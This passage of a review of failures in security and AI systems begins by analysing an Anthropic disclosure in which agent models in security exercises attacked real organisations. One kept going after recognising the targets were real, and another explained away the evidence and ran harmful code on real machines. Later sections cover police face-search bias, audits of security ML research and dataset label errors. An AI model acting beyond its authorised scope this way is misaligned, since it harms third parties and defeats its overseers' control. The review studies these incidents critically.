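| Opus 4.7 | 4, all against one organisation | Eventually recognised in every run that the system was real | The attack continued, reaching credentials and several hundred rows of live data |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Noted that the plan would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that this was a simulation | Harmful code ran on 15 real systems, and the model entered a security company's infrastructure |
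| Internal research model | 1 | Treated real machines as simulated for most of the run, then recognised that one it had entered was real | The model stopped the attack |

Opus 4.7 is the oldest of the three models and the internal model is the newest. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but warns that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. That caution is necessary because each model faced a different scenario with different clues, and two of the models had only one affected run each. The internal model may have stopped because it was newer, or because its clue was clearer, since the machine it had entered was in a cloud account unconnected to the exercise.

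#### Operational failure or alignment failure

Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and surroundings. In an alignment failure, the model itself behaves in a way its developers don't want, even though its surroundings work correctly.

There is a good case for this judgement. The models had received a false description of their situation. Security exercises often include realistic details, so looking real doesn't prove that a target is real. Anthropic found no run in which a model pursued a goal of its own or deliberately tried to escape. A closed connection would have prevented all six break-ins.

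These points explain how the models reached real systems better than they explain why the models continued their attacks. Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real in all four of its runs and continued each time. In one passage, Anthropic says that in two of these runs the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, but it later gives this reason for every run in which a model recognised a real system and continued. If the first passage is right, there is no published explanation for why Opus 4.7 continued in the other two runs.

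Mythos 5 is a harder case. In its written reasoning, the model correctly identified what it would mean if the internet were real, then dismissed the possibility on weak grounds, including that the machines' calendar showed the year 2026. Anthropic says the model went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed, and plans further training on this. That plan fits awkwardly with a diagnosis that puts most of the blame on the harness, because training is a repair to the model.

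The two diagnoses are compatible. Every incident required an open connection, but in the Opus 4.7 runs the damage also depended on the model not stopping when it had reason to. Calling the whole affair operational understates the model's role. Anthropic also has an interest in the operational explanation, because a flaw in a model it sells would worry customers more than a badly configured test. But the evidence against its preferred explanation comes from its own post, which it could have written less candidly.

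An experiment could separate the causes better than the transcripts can. Researchers could run all three models many times in a sealed copy of each scenario, varying whether the false statement about internet access was included and how clear the signs were that the targets were real. Anthropic thinks the models probably would not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope, but it reports no such test.

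No independent review has settled the matter. In July Anthropic was discussing one with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR would have access to all the transcripts and some access to the models. In a later post Anthropic still described the review as planned, and METR does not appear to have published any findings by early October 2026. Anthropic promised to release the transcript of the Mythos 5 run but withheld the others for the time being to protect the organisations. Outsiders therefore can't check the four Opus 4.7 runs, where the company's judgement is most open to doubt.

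The company's fixes are mostly operational. It plans to monitor transcripts continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and check its suppliers more rigorously. It also encourages other developers to do similar reviews.

### Face searches of the Police National Database

A wrong result in a face search is harder to recognise than a missing invoice or a break-in, because each wrong face looks plausible and officers expect to discard some of the faces they receive. Testers need searches whose right answers they already know to find a pattern in the errors.

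After a crime, British police use *retrospective facial recognition* to compare a picture of an unknown person, for example from a security camera, with photographs taken in custody. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says forces and other agencies search the roughly 19 million custody images in the Police National Database about 25,000 times a month. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must check any match and look for other evidence before acting on it.

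The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, commissioned a test of the software from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The laboratory's report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), examines version 5.5 of a product made by Cognitec. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, most from acting agencies and some police cadets under 18. It added about 180,000 real custody images to the database, with about 30,000 from each combination of two genders and three ethnic groups.

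The testers ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photographs were in the database. With no minimum score, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of these searches. The testers also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database. Whether these searches returned a face depended on the *face-match threshold*, the similarity score above which the software returns a match. In the table, a false match is a search from this second group that returned at least one face.

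| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | False match, Black women | False match, White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false-match rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for White people. It was also higher for women than for men, and for people under 42 than for older people. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches, but the software then found Black volunteers less often (87%) than White (91%) or Asian (98%) volunteers.

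In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey wrote that at certain settings the software produces false positives almost 100 times as often for Black women as for White women. This matches the false positive rates at a threshold of 0.80, which are 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for White women. But the standard error of the rate for White women is as large as the rate, so the true ratio could be very different. At a threshold of 0.70, the ratio is about 5. The evidence for a large difference between ethnic groups is strong, but "100 times" is a poor measure of its size.

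People whose custody photographs are in the database are most at risk from a false match, because an officer may wrongly treat one of them as a suspect. Most false matches come from the same demographic group as the person in the search picture, so each group's risk also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated that at a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 37% of the top-ranked false matches if police searched equally for all six groups. If searches followed arrest numbers, the share would fall to 9%, still far above their share of arrests, which is about 1%.

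#### What the test could locate

The laboratory's test showed at which thresholds and for which groups the software failed, but it was not designed to find out why the scores differ. The software may simply give higher scores to pairs of Asian faces, whether or not they show the same person, which would raise both correct and false matches. Too few Asian and Black faces in the training data might produce some of the differences, but the laboratory tested finished software and did not examine how Cognitec had trained it. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that version 5.5 dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has updated it several times. Running a newer version on the same photographs would show whether an overdue update was part of the problem.

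The rates in real use may also differ from those in the table. The volunteers' photographs were generally good, but a security camera may capture a small, blurred face. The database in real use is about a hundred times as large as the one in the test, so it may contain more lookalikes. Black women account for about 1% of arrests in the figures the laboratory cites. If the same share holds for the 19 million custody images, about 190,000 of them show Black women, over six times as many as in the test.

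#### A finding that police had for over a year

Police upgraded the software in 2021. According to Wilding and Boffey, Home Office tests in 2022 found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between ethnic groups. In *Police: Biometrics*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Sarah Jones (2026) said the laboratory gave the Home Office its first findings in March 2024. Ministers learned of them in October 2024, and the Home Office published the report in December 2025, 21 months after receiving the first findings. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the data protection regulator, said it was disappointed that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

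Wilding and Boffey obtained documents showing that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold to reduce it. The council reversed the decision the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

Out of 1,000 searches, 420 that would have returned a match at the old threshold no longer did. Depending on how many of those matches were correct, the police may have lost hundreds of real leads or spared innocent people from scrutiny. The laboratory's results make a large loss of real leads seem unlikely, since even at 0.90 the software found about 92% of the people it should have. But the laboratory's photographs were better than most police pictures, and a high threshold may reject many more correct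 matches when the picture is poor. Settling the argument would require records of which matches investigators later confirmed.

Those records are often missing. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* describes a 2026 inspection by HMICFRS, the official police inspectorate, which found that forces often lacked the information to judge how well they used face searches. National rules also require an audit of 1% of search records. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that 22 forces sent in no audit return or an incomplete one, and seven had not appointed an auditor.

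These gaps also give less reason to trust that human checks prevent harm. According to the police chiefs' documents, by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. But a wrongful arrest may never appear in that count if forces don't record how they used a match. LBC's account of the inspection mentions a small number of cases where officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action. According to HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to confirm a match by other means.

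As a long-term fix, the Home Office has bought a new algorithm to replace the old one. The laboratory tested this one too, and the Home Office says police can use it at settings with no significant variation between demographic groups. It planned for police to trial the algorithm in early 2026. In the meantime, the police reissued their training and guidance. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*, which covers audits that ran until March 2026, still describes the replacement as a plan. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns for tighter limits on the technology, says the inspectorate found police still using the old algorithm.

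### Incident databases

Several projects collect cases like these so that others can learn from them. One, the AI Incident Database, lists the police finding as Incident 1305 and includes The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025). The entry makes the case easy to find, but the newspaper article leaves out details an investigator needs, such as the laboratory's thresholds, sample sizes and standard errors, which are in the original test report.

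The entries are also hard to count. Incident 1305 concerns software that police use about 25,000 times a month and have used for years, yet it counts as one entry, the same as a single mistaken identification in a shop. Anthropic's disclosure could count as one incident, three or six, depending on whether the database counts misconfigurations, organisations or runs. Mistaken diagnoses can also add incidents that don't belong in the total. Microsoft attributed Exchange Online's February 2026 fault to a rule, but a database that relied on the wrong account would record it as a machine-learning failure.

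Comparisons between kinds of system are also unreliable, because owners disclose some failures much more readily than others. Suppose that email filters fail 1,000 times in a year and their owners disclose 1% of the failures, while AI agents fail 50 times in tests and their owners disclose 40%. A database would then hold 10 filter failures and 20 agent failures, although the filters had 20 times as many failures. Even a complete list of failures would not give a failure rate, which also requires the number of times people used each system. Microsoft, for example, had not said how many Exchange Online customers the Gmail fault affected or how many messages the model had judged correctly.

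Trends over time have a similar weakness. Anthropic's incidents began in April 2026 but could not have entered any public count before the end of July, and the company found them only because it searched its old transcripts. If other developers follow its suggestion and search theirs, the number of known incidents may rise sharply even if agents are failing no more often than before.

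## Audits of published security research and its datasets

Published research is easier to examine than failures inside companies, because anyone can read the papers and researchers often release their data and code. In an *audit*, reviewers check a sample of papers or data records against a fixed list of faults to estimate how common each fault is. They then remove a fault and rerun some of the experiments to measure how much it changes the results.

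### Ten pitfalls in 30 papers

Arp and colleagues audited 30 papers published over ten years at the four leading security conferences, on topics such as malware, network intrusions and vulnerable code. They looked for ten *pitfalls*, which are mistakes in method that can make a system look better than it is, and grouped them by the stage of work in which they occur.

| Stage | Pitfall | What goes wrong |
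|---|---|---|
| Data collection and labelling | Sampling bias | The data does not represent what the system will meet in use |
| | Label inaccuracy | Some labels are wrong, or become wrong over time |
| Design and learning | Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice |
| | Spurious correlations | The model learns a shortcut |
| | Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune the threshold or other settings on the test data |
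| Performance evaluation | Inappropriate baseline | Nobody compares the system with simpler or competing methods |
| | Inappropriate performance measures | The reported score hides something that matters in use |
| | Base-rate fallacy | Researchers interpret the scores as if attacks were common |
| Deployment and operation | Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tests the system in realistic conditions |
| | Inappropriate threat model | Researchers ignore attacks on the model itself |

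Data snooping, also called *data leakage*, occurs when a model is trained with information that would not be available in real use. It can happen even when researchers keep the training and test sets apart. For example, they might calculate how common each word is across the whole collection before splitting it, so that the training features reflect the test messages. They might also remove outliers using statistics from both sets, or train on newer data than they test on.

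Two of six reviewers read each paper independently, and a third helped settle disputes. When they could not decide between two verdicts, they chose the one that favoured the paper. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.832 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and anything above 0.8 counts as reliable.

Sampling bias affected 90% of the papers Arp and colleagues reviewed at least partly, and data snooping affected 73%. Lab-only evaluation, inappropriate measures and inappropriate threat models each affected more than half. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances found. The true number of pitfalls may be higher, because readers can't detect leakage in a paper that doesn't explain how it split its data. Arp and colleagues chose the papers as representative examples, not at random, so the percentages are only a rough guide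 to the rest of the field.

Arp and colleagues also asked 135 of the papers' authors for their views. The 49 who replied had worked on 13 of the 30 papers. All of them accepted that at least one pitfall might affect their own paper, and on average they named 2.77. This partly supports the reviewers' findings, although authors who disagreed may have been less inclined to answer. When asked whether data snooping was easy to avoid, 44% neither agreed nor disagreed. Arp and colleagues took this as a sign that researchers don't share a clear idea of what data snooping covers.

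### Removing a pitfall and measuring again

Arp and colleagues then ran four case studies, the first on Android malware. Researchers often draw samples from AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps. About 80% of its apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps that at least ten virus scanners flag come from Chinese markets. A researcher who ignores this difference will mostly compare harmless apps from Google Play with malicious apps from Chinese markets.

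*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* tested how the source of malicious apps affects malware detection. It combined 10,000 harmless Google Play apps with 1,000 malicious ones, taken from Chinese markets in the first dataset and from Google Play in the second. It trained a model on each dataset using the features of DREBIN, an established malware detector. *Recall*, the share of malicious apps detected, fell from 96.4% on the first dataset to 84.6% on the second, so more than four times as many went undetected. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because harmless apps outnumbered malicious ones ten to one. The web address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most towards calling an app harmless, so the model had partly learned to recognise which shop an app came from.

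The fall in recall may overstate the effect of this shortcut, because the second data set also contained different malware. Malicious apps that got past Google's checks may be harder to recognise whatever features a model uses. Deleting the features that reveal which app store an app came from, then testing on the same apps, would separate the two effects.

The second case concerned systems that identify who wrote a piece of source code. The data came from a contest in which 204 programmers each solved the same eight problems. Many contestants pasted a personal template into every file, mostly code the solution never used. When Arp and colleagues removed the unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading systems fell by 48%. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained the systems, accuracy was only 6% below its original level for one and 7% for the other.

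The 48% figure is the relevant one for a police force that has already bought one of these systems, since a suspect's code won't contain a contest template. For a researcher choosing a method, the smaller figures are somewhat reassuring, because the systems used better evidence once the templates were gone. An audit that reported only one of these results would make the templates look either very damaging or almost harmless.

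In the other two cases, a much simpler method did better than a complex one. VulDeePecker, a neural network for finding vulnerable code, caught 81.8% of vulnerable snippets at a false-positive rate of 2.9%. A linear model that used runs of three symbols caught 96.3% at the same false-positive rate, with about one eighteenth as many parameters. The network seemed to rely on incidental details such as brackets and memory buffer sizes. For example, 96 of the 100 buffers of size 1,024 were in harmless code.

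Kitsune, an intrusion detector, calculates 115 features for every packet of network traffic and feeds them through 13 small neural networks. On a recording of the Mirai malware spreading, it caught 88.2% of malicious packets at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows caught 99.6%. Harmless traffic appeared to stop when the attack began, and the attack sent so many packets that counting them was enough to detect it. This is better evidence against the recording than against Kitsune, because researchers can't use a recording on which packet counting works almost perfectly to judge whether a more complex detector is worth having.

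Arp and colleagues chose all four cases from fields in which they had published. The cases show that pitfalls can change results substantially, but the sizes of these changes can't be assumed to hold for the other papers.

### "Chasing Shadows"

Researchers often use a large language model that another organisation built, and they may not know what text it was trained on or exactly which version they are using. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) audited research that relies on language models. The team screened more than 1,000 candidate papers from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, and kept all 72 that depended on a language model. Two of the fifteen reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls.

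| Pitfall | What researchers did | Present, at least partly | Likely | Discussed by the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Trained on internet data without checking it for harmful content | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| Label inaccuracy | Let a model label data and did not check the labels | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Data leakage | Used a model that may have trained on the test items | 20 | 27 | 10 |
| Model collapse | Trained on data that another model had generated | 10 | – | 0 |
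| Spurious correlations | Let the model rely on features unrelated to the task | 5 | 17 | 2 |
| Context truncation | Cut inputs short because the model could not take them whole | 18 | 6 | 10 |
| Prompt sensitivity | Used one fixed or vague instruction for every model | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Surrogate fallacy | Drew conclusions about models they had not tested | 33 | 1 | 5 |
| Model ambiguity | Did not identify the exact version of the model | 62 | – | 0 |

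All 72 papers had at least one pitfall, and they discussed only 15.7% of the cases. Model ambiguity alone affects 62 of the papers, which makes the first finding less serious. Leaving out a version number, for example, makes an experiment hard to repeat but doesn't make the result wrong. The reviewers also agreed less than those in the earlier audit, although the two audits measured agreement on different scales. Their average Fleiss' kappa was 0.55, which statisticians usually call moderate.

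#### How much of the leakage is real

*Chasing Shadows* reports that data leakage was present or likely in 47 papers, or 65%. (A later passage gives 57%, which doesn't match the paper's own counts.) In 27 of the 47, leakage was only "likely", a rating reviewers could give when, for example, the test data had been public before the model's training ended. Such a model could have trained on the test data, but nobody showed that it did. The first audit had no "likely" category, so its 73% for data snooping can't be fairly compared with the 65%.

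Evertz and colleagues measured what leakage can do by causing it deliberately. They took three data sets of vulnerable code and trained a model called CodeT5+ on each, adding between 20% and 100% of the test items to the training data. They scored it by F1, which combines recall *R* with *precision* *P*, the share of flagged items that really are vulnerable:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Leaking 20% of the test items raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and the score rose almost linearly with the share leaked. Simple memorisation would produce this pattern. If a model correctly classifies a share *a* of unfamiliar items and every leaked item, its accuracy when a share *λ* of the test is leaked is *a* + *λ*(1 − *a*). With *a* at 60% and *λ* at 20%, accuracy rises from 60% to 68%, although the model is no better at finding vulnerabilities.

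They then looked for leakage in seven models built by other organisations, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek. They used PrimeVul, a 2024 collection of real vulnerabilities in public C and C++ projects. They gave each model the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 descriptions of code changes, and asked for the rest. No model completed any of them, even approximately. They also found no trace of the projects in the web archives listed as training data for GPT-3.

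They overstate this result when they call it strong evidence that leakage is unlikely in this case. A model can learn from an example without being able to recite it, and code can reach a model by routes other than a web archive. Running the same test on the CodeT5+ models that had certainly trained on the leaked functions would show how often it misses real leakage. Still, the result is some evidence against leakage in PrimeVul, which draws on well-known public projects, the kind of data a reviewer would suspect. Some of the 27 "likely" papers may therefore have sound results.

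#### Shortened code, changing versions and generated data

A language model reads text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and can take only a limited number at once. Eight of the 15 vulnerability-detection papers used at least one model limited to 512 tokens or fewer. Evertz and colleagues found that about half of the vulnerable functions in their three data sets were longer than that, from 42% in one set to 65% in PrimeVul. If the dangerous line is past the limit, truncation removes it and the model receives harmless code labeled "vulnerable", even if the label was correct for the whole function. Models that accept longer inputs reduce the problem, but they don't help when the vulnerability depends on code outside the function.

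Evertz and colleagues tested whether the model version matters by repeating a published experiment on detecting hateful posts. The original paper identified the model only as GPT-4. Recall was 82% with one OpenAI model, 62% with another and 41% with a third. The three are not strictly versions of one model, because one is GPT-4.1 and Evertz and colleagues list another under GPT-4 Turbo in their second experiment.

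In the second experiment, which is a cleaner test, Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret to keep and made 1,000 attempts to extract it. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% of the time against the next. Reporting either figure simply for "GPT-3.5 Turbo" would mislead readers about the other version. These models are old now, but developers still update models. Recording the exact version and date avoids the problem and takes almost no effort.

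In ten papers, researchers trained models on data that other models had generated. None of the papers discussed the risk of *model collapse*, in which errors build up and variety disappears as models learn from one another's output. Evertz and colleagues trained a small coding model on 50,000 Python samples, had it generate a new set, trained the next model on that set, and continued for ten generations. They scored each generation's output by the first model's *perplexity*, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. Over the generations, perplexity rose on average and became more variable.

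This shows that generated code drifts away from real code, but not how many more bugs it contains, because perplexity doesn't measure whether a program works. The experiment also used only generated data for ten rounds. Training once on a mixture of real and generated examples carries a much smaller risk of collapse. The audit counted ten papers whose models were trained on generated data, which doesn't mean that those models collapsed.

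### Errors in an intrusion dataset

Auditing papers one at a time can miss a fault that many of them share because they used the same data. CIC-IDS2017 is one of the most widely used data sets for intrusion detection. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity created it in July 2017 by running harmless activity and 14 kinds of attack on a test network for five days. The institute's CICFlowMeter software turned the recorded packets into about 2.8 million *flows*, each summarising one connection in about 80 numbers.

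For *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen read CICFlowMeter's code and inspected the traffic by hand. Under TCP, the internet's main connection protocol, a connection closes only after both sides have signalled that they are finished. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first signal and recorded the last few packets as a separate flow with the same label. These extra flows made up 25.9% of the data set and around half of some attack classes. The largest attack class, with about 230,000 flows, came from a tool that was supposed to hold connections open but instead sent the server requests to close them, so the attack could not work as intended.

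#### From a wrong label to a false conclusion

One of the attacks was a *botnet*, a group of infected machines that take orders from a central controller. The data set's creators labelled flows by address and time, so any flow between an attacker and a victim during an attack received that attack's label, regardless of its contents.

The infected machines tried to connect to the controller, which refused about two thirds of the attempts. These failed connections carried no commands or stolen data but were still labeled "Bot", and they made up most of the "Bot" examples. Because a refused connection usually contains a reset packet, which ends it immediately, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) learned to treat a reset as a sign of a botnet.

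The test set had the same labels, so it could not reveal the mistake directly. The model found only 45% of the "Bot" flows, but a researcher could easily miss this clue. These flows made up about 0.07% of the data, so even a model that missed them all would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, and the overall accuracy was 0.99. Readers who saw only that figure could conclude that the system detects botnets, when it had mainly learned to detect refused connections. In a real network, such a system could raise an alarm whenever a busy server refused a connection, and miss a bot that had reached its controller.

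Engelen and colleagues repaired the flows and gave the empty connections a separate label, "Attempted", which they counted as harmless in their tests. This reduced the "Bot" class from 2,208 flows to 738. Recall for the class rose to 99%, while overall accuracy stayed at 0.99. The new model still relied heavily on resets, but now their absence was an important sign of a botnet. The absence of a reset separates successful connections from the failed ones now counted as harmless, but most ordinary connections also lack a reset, so a recall of 99% doesn't prove that the model has learned how botnets behave.

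Whether the original labels were wrong also depends on what the detector is meant to find. A machine that keeps trying to reach a botnet's controller is infected even if the controller doesn't respond, and a security analyst would want to know about it. Engelen and colleagues argue that a detector that judges each flow separately cannot tell such an attempt from any other failed connection. Their "Attempted" label lets other researchers decide whether to count these flows as malicious.

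#### Corrections that needed correcting

Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, reported many undocumented errors in CIC-IDS2017 and its 2018 successor, rebuilt the datasets and published the labelling rules for the first time. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* described duplicated packets, out-of-order packets and mislabelled attacks.

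In *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity*, Pekar and Jozsa (2024) found that the first repair of CIC-IDS2017 had introduced an oddity, with some flows now containing more than 100 closing or reset signals. Pekar and Jozsa built two further versions with different software. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists others, so the name "CIC-IDS2017" can now refer to at least seven datasets. If a paper doesn't specify the version, readers can't tell which data it used, just as they can't tell which version of a model was used when a paper says only "GPT-4".

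Correcting the dataset made little difference to some results. Pekar and Jozsa trained random forests on five versions of the dataset and got high scores on every one. On Tuesday's traffic, the average F1 for telling attacks apart was 0.9925 with the original data and 0.9999 with the first correction. They could not confirm the large improvements that earlier teams had reported. Part of the disagreement may come from averaging, because Engelen and colleagues found their improvements in small classes that barely affect an average. Pekar and Jozsa also argue convincingly that a flexible model can learn the patterns in faulty measurements and score well on a test with the same faults.

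Naive Bayes, a simpler method, was much more sensitive to the corrections. On Thursday's traffic, its precision was 3.7% with the first correction and 95% with the second. The second correction had fixed the labels of some port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for openings. Before that, the model may have been correctly flagging real scans that were mislabeled as harmless and therefore counted as false alarms.

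Researchers are still cleaning the data. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) used a corrected version and also removed exact duplicates and identical flows with conflicting labels. This left 7,695 port-scan flows, while Engelen and colleagues' final version has about 159,000. Repeated flows may be accurate records, because a scan sends thousands of nearly identical probes. But if researchers split them at random between training and test data, most of the scans in the test data will have copies in the training data.

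### Vulnerable code with the wrong label

Data sets of vulnerable code have more basic labelling problems. Their creators usually look for a *commit* (a saved change to a program) that repaired a known vulnerability, then label the earlier version of every function it changed as vulnerable. *DiverseVul* (2023) found three ways this goes wrong. The vulnerability may be spread across several functions, so that none of them shows it alone. A harmless function may have needed a small change to work with the repaired one. Or the developer may have tidied the spacing of an unrelated function in the same commit.

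By this standard, only 25% of the "vulnerable" labels in BigVul, a popular dataset, were correct. The standard is strict. For example, it treats a function that calls a vulnerable one as safe, while another audit from the same period counted such functions as vulnerable. The 25% figure therefore depends partly on how "vulnerable" is defined.

Labelling errors on this scale can make a poor detector score higher than a perfect one. Suppose 1,000 functions in a test set are labelled vulnerable, but only 250 of them are. A perfect detector would flag only those 250, so its measured recall would be 25%. A model that had learned which functions developers tend to change during a repair could score much higher without recognising any vulnerability.

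In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023), Croft, Babar and Kholoosi examined four leading data sets. They judged 20% to 71% of vulnerability labels in the real-world data sets inaccurate and found that 17% to 99% of data points were duplicates. Duplicates can leak test items into the training data. If researchers randomly assign 80% of items to the training set, a test item with one other copy has an 80% chance of also being in it. With three other copies, the chance is about 99% (1 − 0.2³). *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that models score lower when researchers remove duplicates.

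Some duplicates also have conflicting labels. The survey explains that this can happen when developers repair the same function twice. The version between the two repairs is labeled safe because it came after the first, and vulnerable because it came before the second. Any detector that gives the same answer for the same code must get one of these labels wrong. *R+R* (2025) considers such items unsuitable for training because a model needs a single label for each example. *Data Quality Issues in Vulnerability Detection Datasets* (2024) shows a more obvious error, in which the repaired version of a function is labeled "vulnerable". A model that learned from many such examples would treat the repair as a sign of a vulnerability.

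Newer data sets address some of these faults but have drawbacks of their own. According to *Direction for Detection*, people labelled the SVEN data set by hand, which improved the labels but made the collection smaller and less representative. CleanVul's creators used a language model to select relevant commits, and users can choose between cleaner labels and a larger set. Using a language model this way introduces a pitfall described in *Chasing Shadows*, because someone still has to check the model's choices.

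### From papers to products

Audits rarely cover the products that companies deploy. A company that sells an intrusion detector doesn't normally let outsiders inspect its training data, and it may never have used CIC-IDS2017. Its own data may be better, or may have undocumented faults. Outsiders can sometimes test the finished product, as the National Physical Laboratory did with the Home Office's face-search software and Evertz and colleagues did with commercial language models. Such tests don't let them inspect the labels or the training data.

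The company could carry out much of an audit without publishing anything. A short program can count exact duplicates across the training and test sets. Staff could check a random sample of the labels. If they examine 200 and find 10 wrong, the error rate for the whole collection is probably between about 2% and 8%. Finding people who can tell a right label from a wrong one is expensive, and even experts disagree about vulnerable code.

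## Measurements over time: drift, monitoring and retraining

An audit examines a detector once, but malware and ordinary software keep changing. To measure how these changes affect detection, researchers train a detector on old data and test it on data from each later month.

### Android malware detectors, month by month

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) trained Android malware detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years. The 129,728 apps came from AndroZoo and were dated January 2014 to December 2016. Their labels came from VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through about 70 antivirus engines. An app counted as malicious if at least four engines flagged it and as harmless if none did. The study excluded apps flagged by one to three engines, about 13% of AndroZoo. A real detector has to judge those apps too, so even this test was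 easier than real use.

TESSERACT sets three rules for a realistic test of a malware classifier. Every training app must be older than every test app. In each test period, the malicious and harmless apps must come from the same months, because otherwise a model can learn to tell old apps from new ones. The test data must also contain a realistic share of malware, which is about 10% for Android by the paper's estimate.

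Two published detectors did far worse under these rules. DREBIN adds up weighted features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid models the order in which an app calls Android functions. The table gives their F1 scores when the training and test data contain the same share of malware.

| Test | DREBIN, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | DREBIN, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
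|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–16 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The scores in the last two columns are high even with the apps in chronological order, but a program that flags every app would score about as well. When 90% of the apps are malicious, such a program has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.95. MaMaDroid's 0.96 is barely better, and DREBIN's 0.94 is slightly worse. With 10% malware, flagging everything scores only 0.18.

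To summarise a detector's performance over time in one number, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed the *area under time*, or AUT. If *f*(*k*) is the score in test month *k* and there are *N* months, then

AUT = [1 / (*N* − 1)] × Σ [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)] / 2, summed from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1.

For monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the neighbouring pairs average 0.8 and 0.6, so the AUT is 0.7. The same scores in reverse order also give 0.7, as does a steady 0.7. The AUT is useful for comparing detectors, but it does not show whether performance is falling, so an operator deciding when to retrain needs the monthly scores.

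Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the original study under the same title, *TESSERACT*, adding two more years of data and bringing the total to 259,230 apps. Without retraining, DREBIN's AUT was 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two. In the original study, a neural network using DREBIN's features seemed to hold up better, with an AUT of 0.64 over two years against DREBIN's 0.58. Over four years the two were almost equal, at 0.49 and 0.50, so two years was too short a period to rank them.

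Other file types showed less drift. A detector for Windows programs had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, and one for PDF files had an AUT of 0.97 over ten weeks. Ten weeks is too short to show much about drift, but the Windows result is a good reason not to apply the Android figures to every detector.

All these tests depend on correct dates, since a wrong date can put a future app into the training data. Pendlebury and colleagues compared the dates of about 25,000 of their apps with the dates on which VirusTotal first received them, and all of them matched. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) still lists reliable dates, along with many samples over a long period, as a requirement for research on drift in malware.

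### Antivirus labels that change

Antivirus engines can change their label for a file even when the file stays the same. For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) took 14,423 Windows files that were new to VirusTotal, had it rescan them every day for 13 months, and recorded the labels from 65 engines. The engines changed their labels 2.57 million times. This is less than 1% of the daily labels, but only 9% of the files kept the same label from every engine throughout. Each change gave an identical file two contradictory labels, so at least one of them was wrong. About 68% of the changes were part of brief reversals, in which an engine typically changed its label and changed it back the next day.

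Combining the engines' votes makes the labels much more stable. When a single vote was enough to call a file malicious, 41.6% of the files were labelled malicious at one time and benign at another. Requiring two votes reduced this to 3.1%, but requiring 40 raised it to 30.2%. Of 93 earlier papers whose labelling method Zhu and colleagues could identify, 50 had used a single vote. *TESSERACT* required four votes, which is within the stable range. In the Windows data used by Kan and colleagues, a file needed 40 votes to be called malicious. Zhu and colleagues found frequent label changes at that threshold, although in a different set of files.

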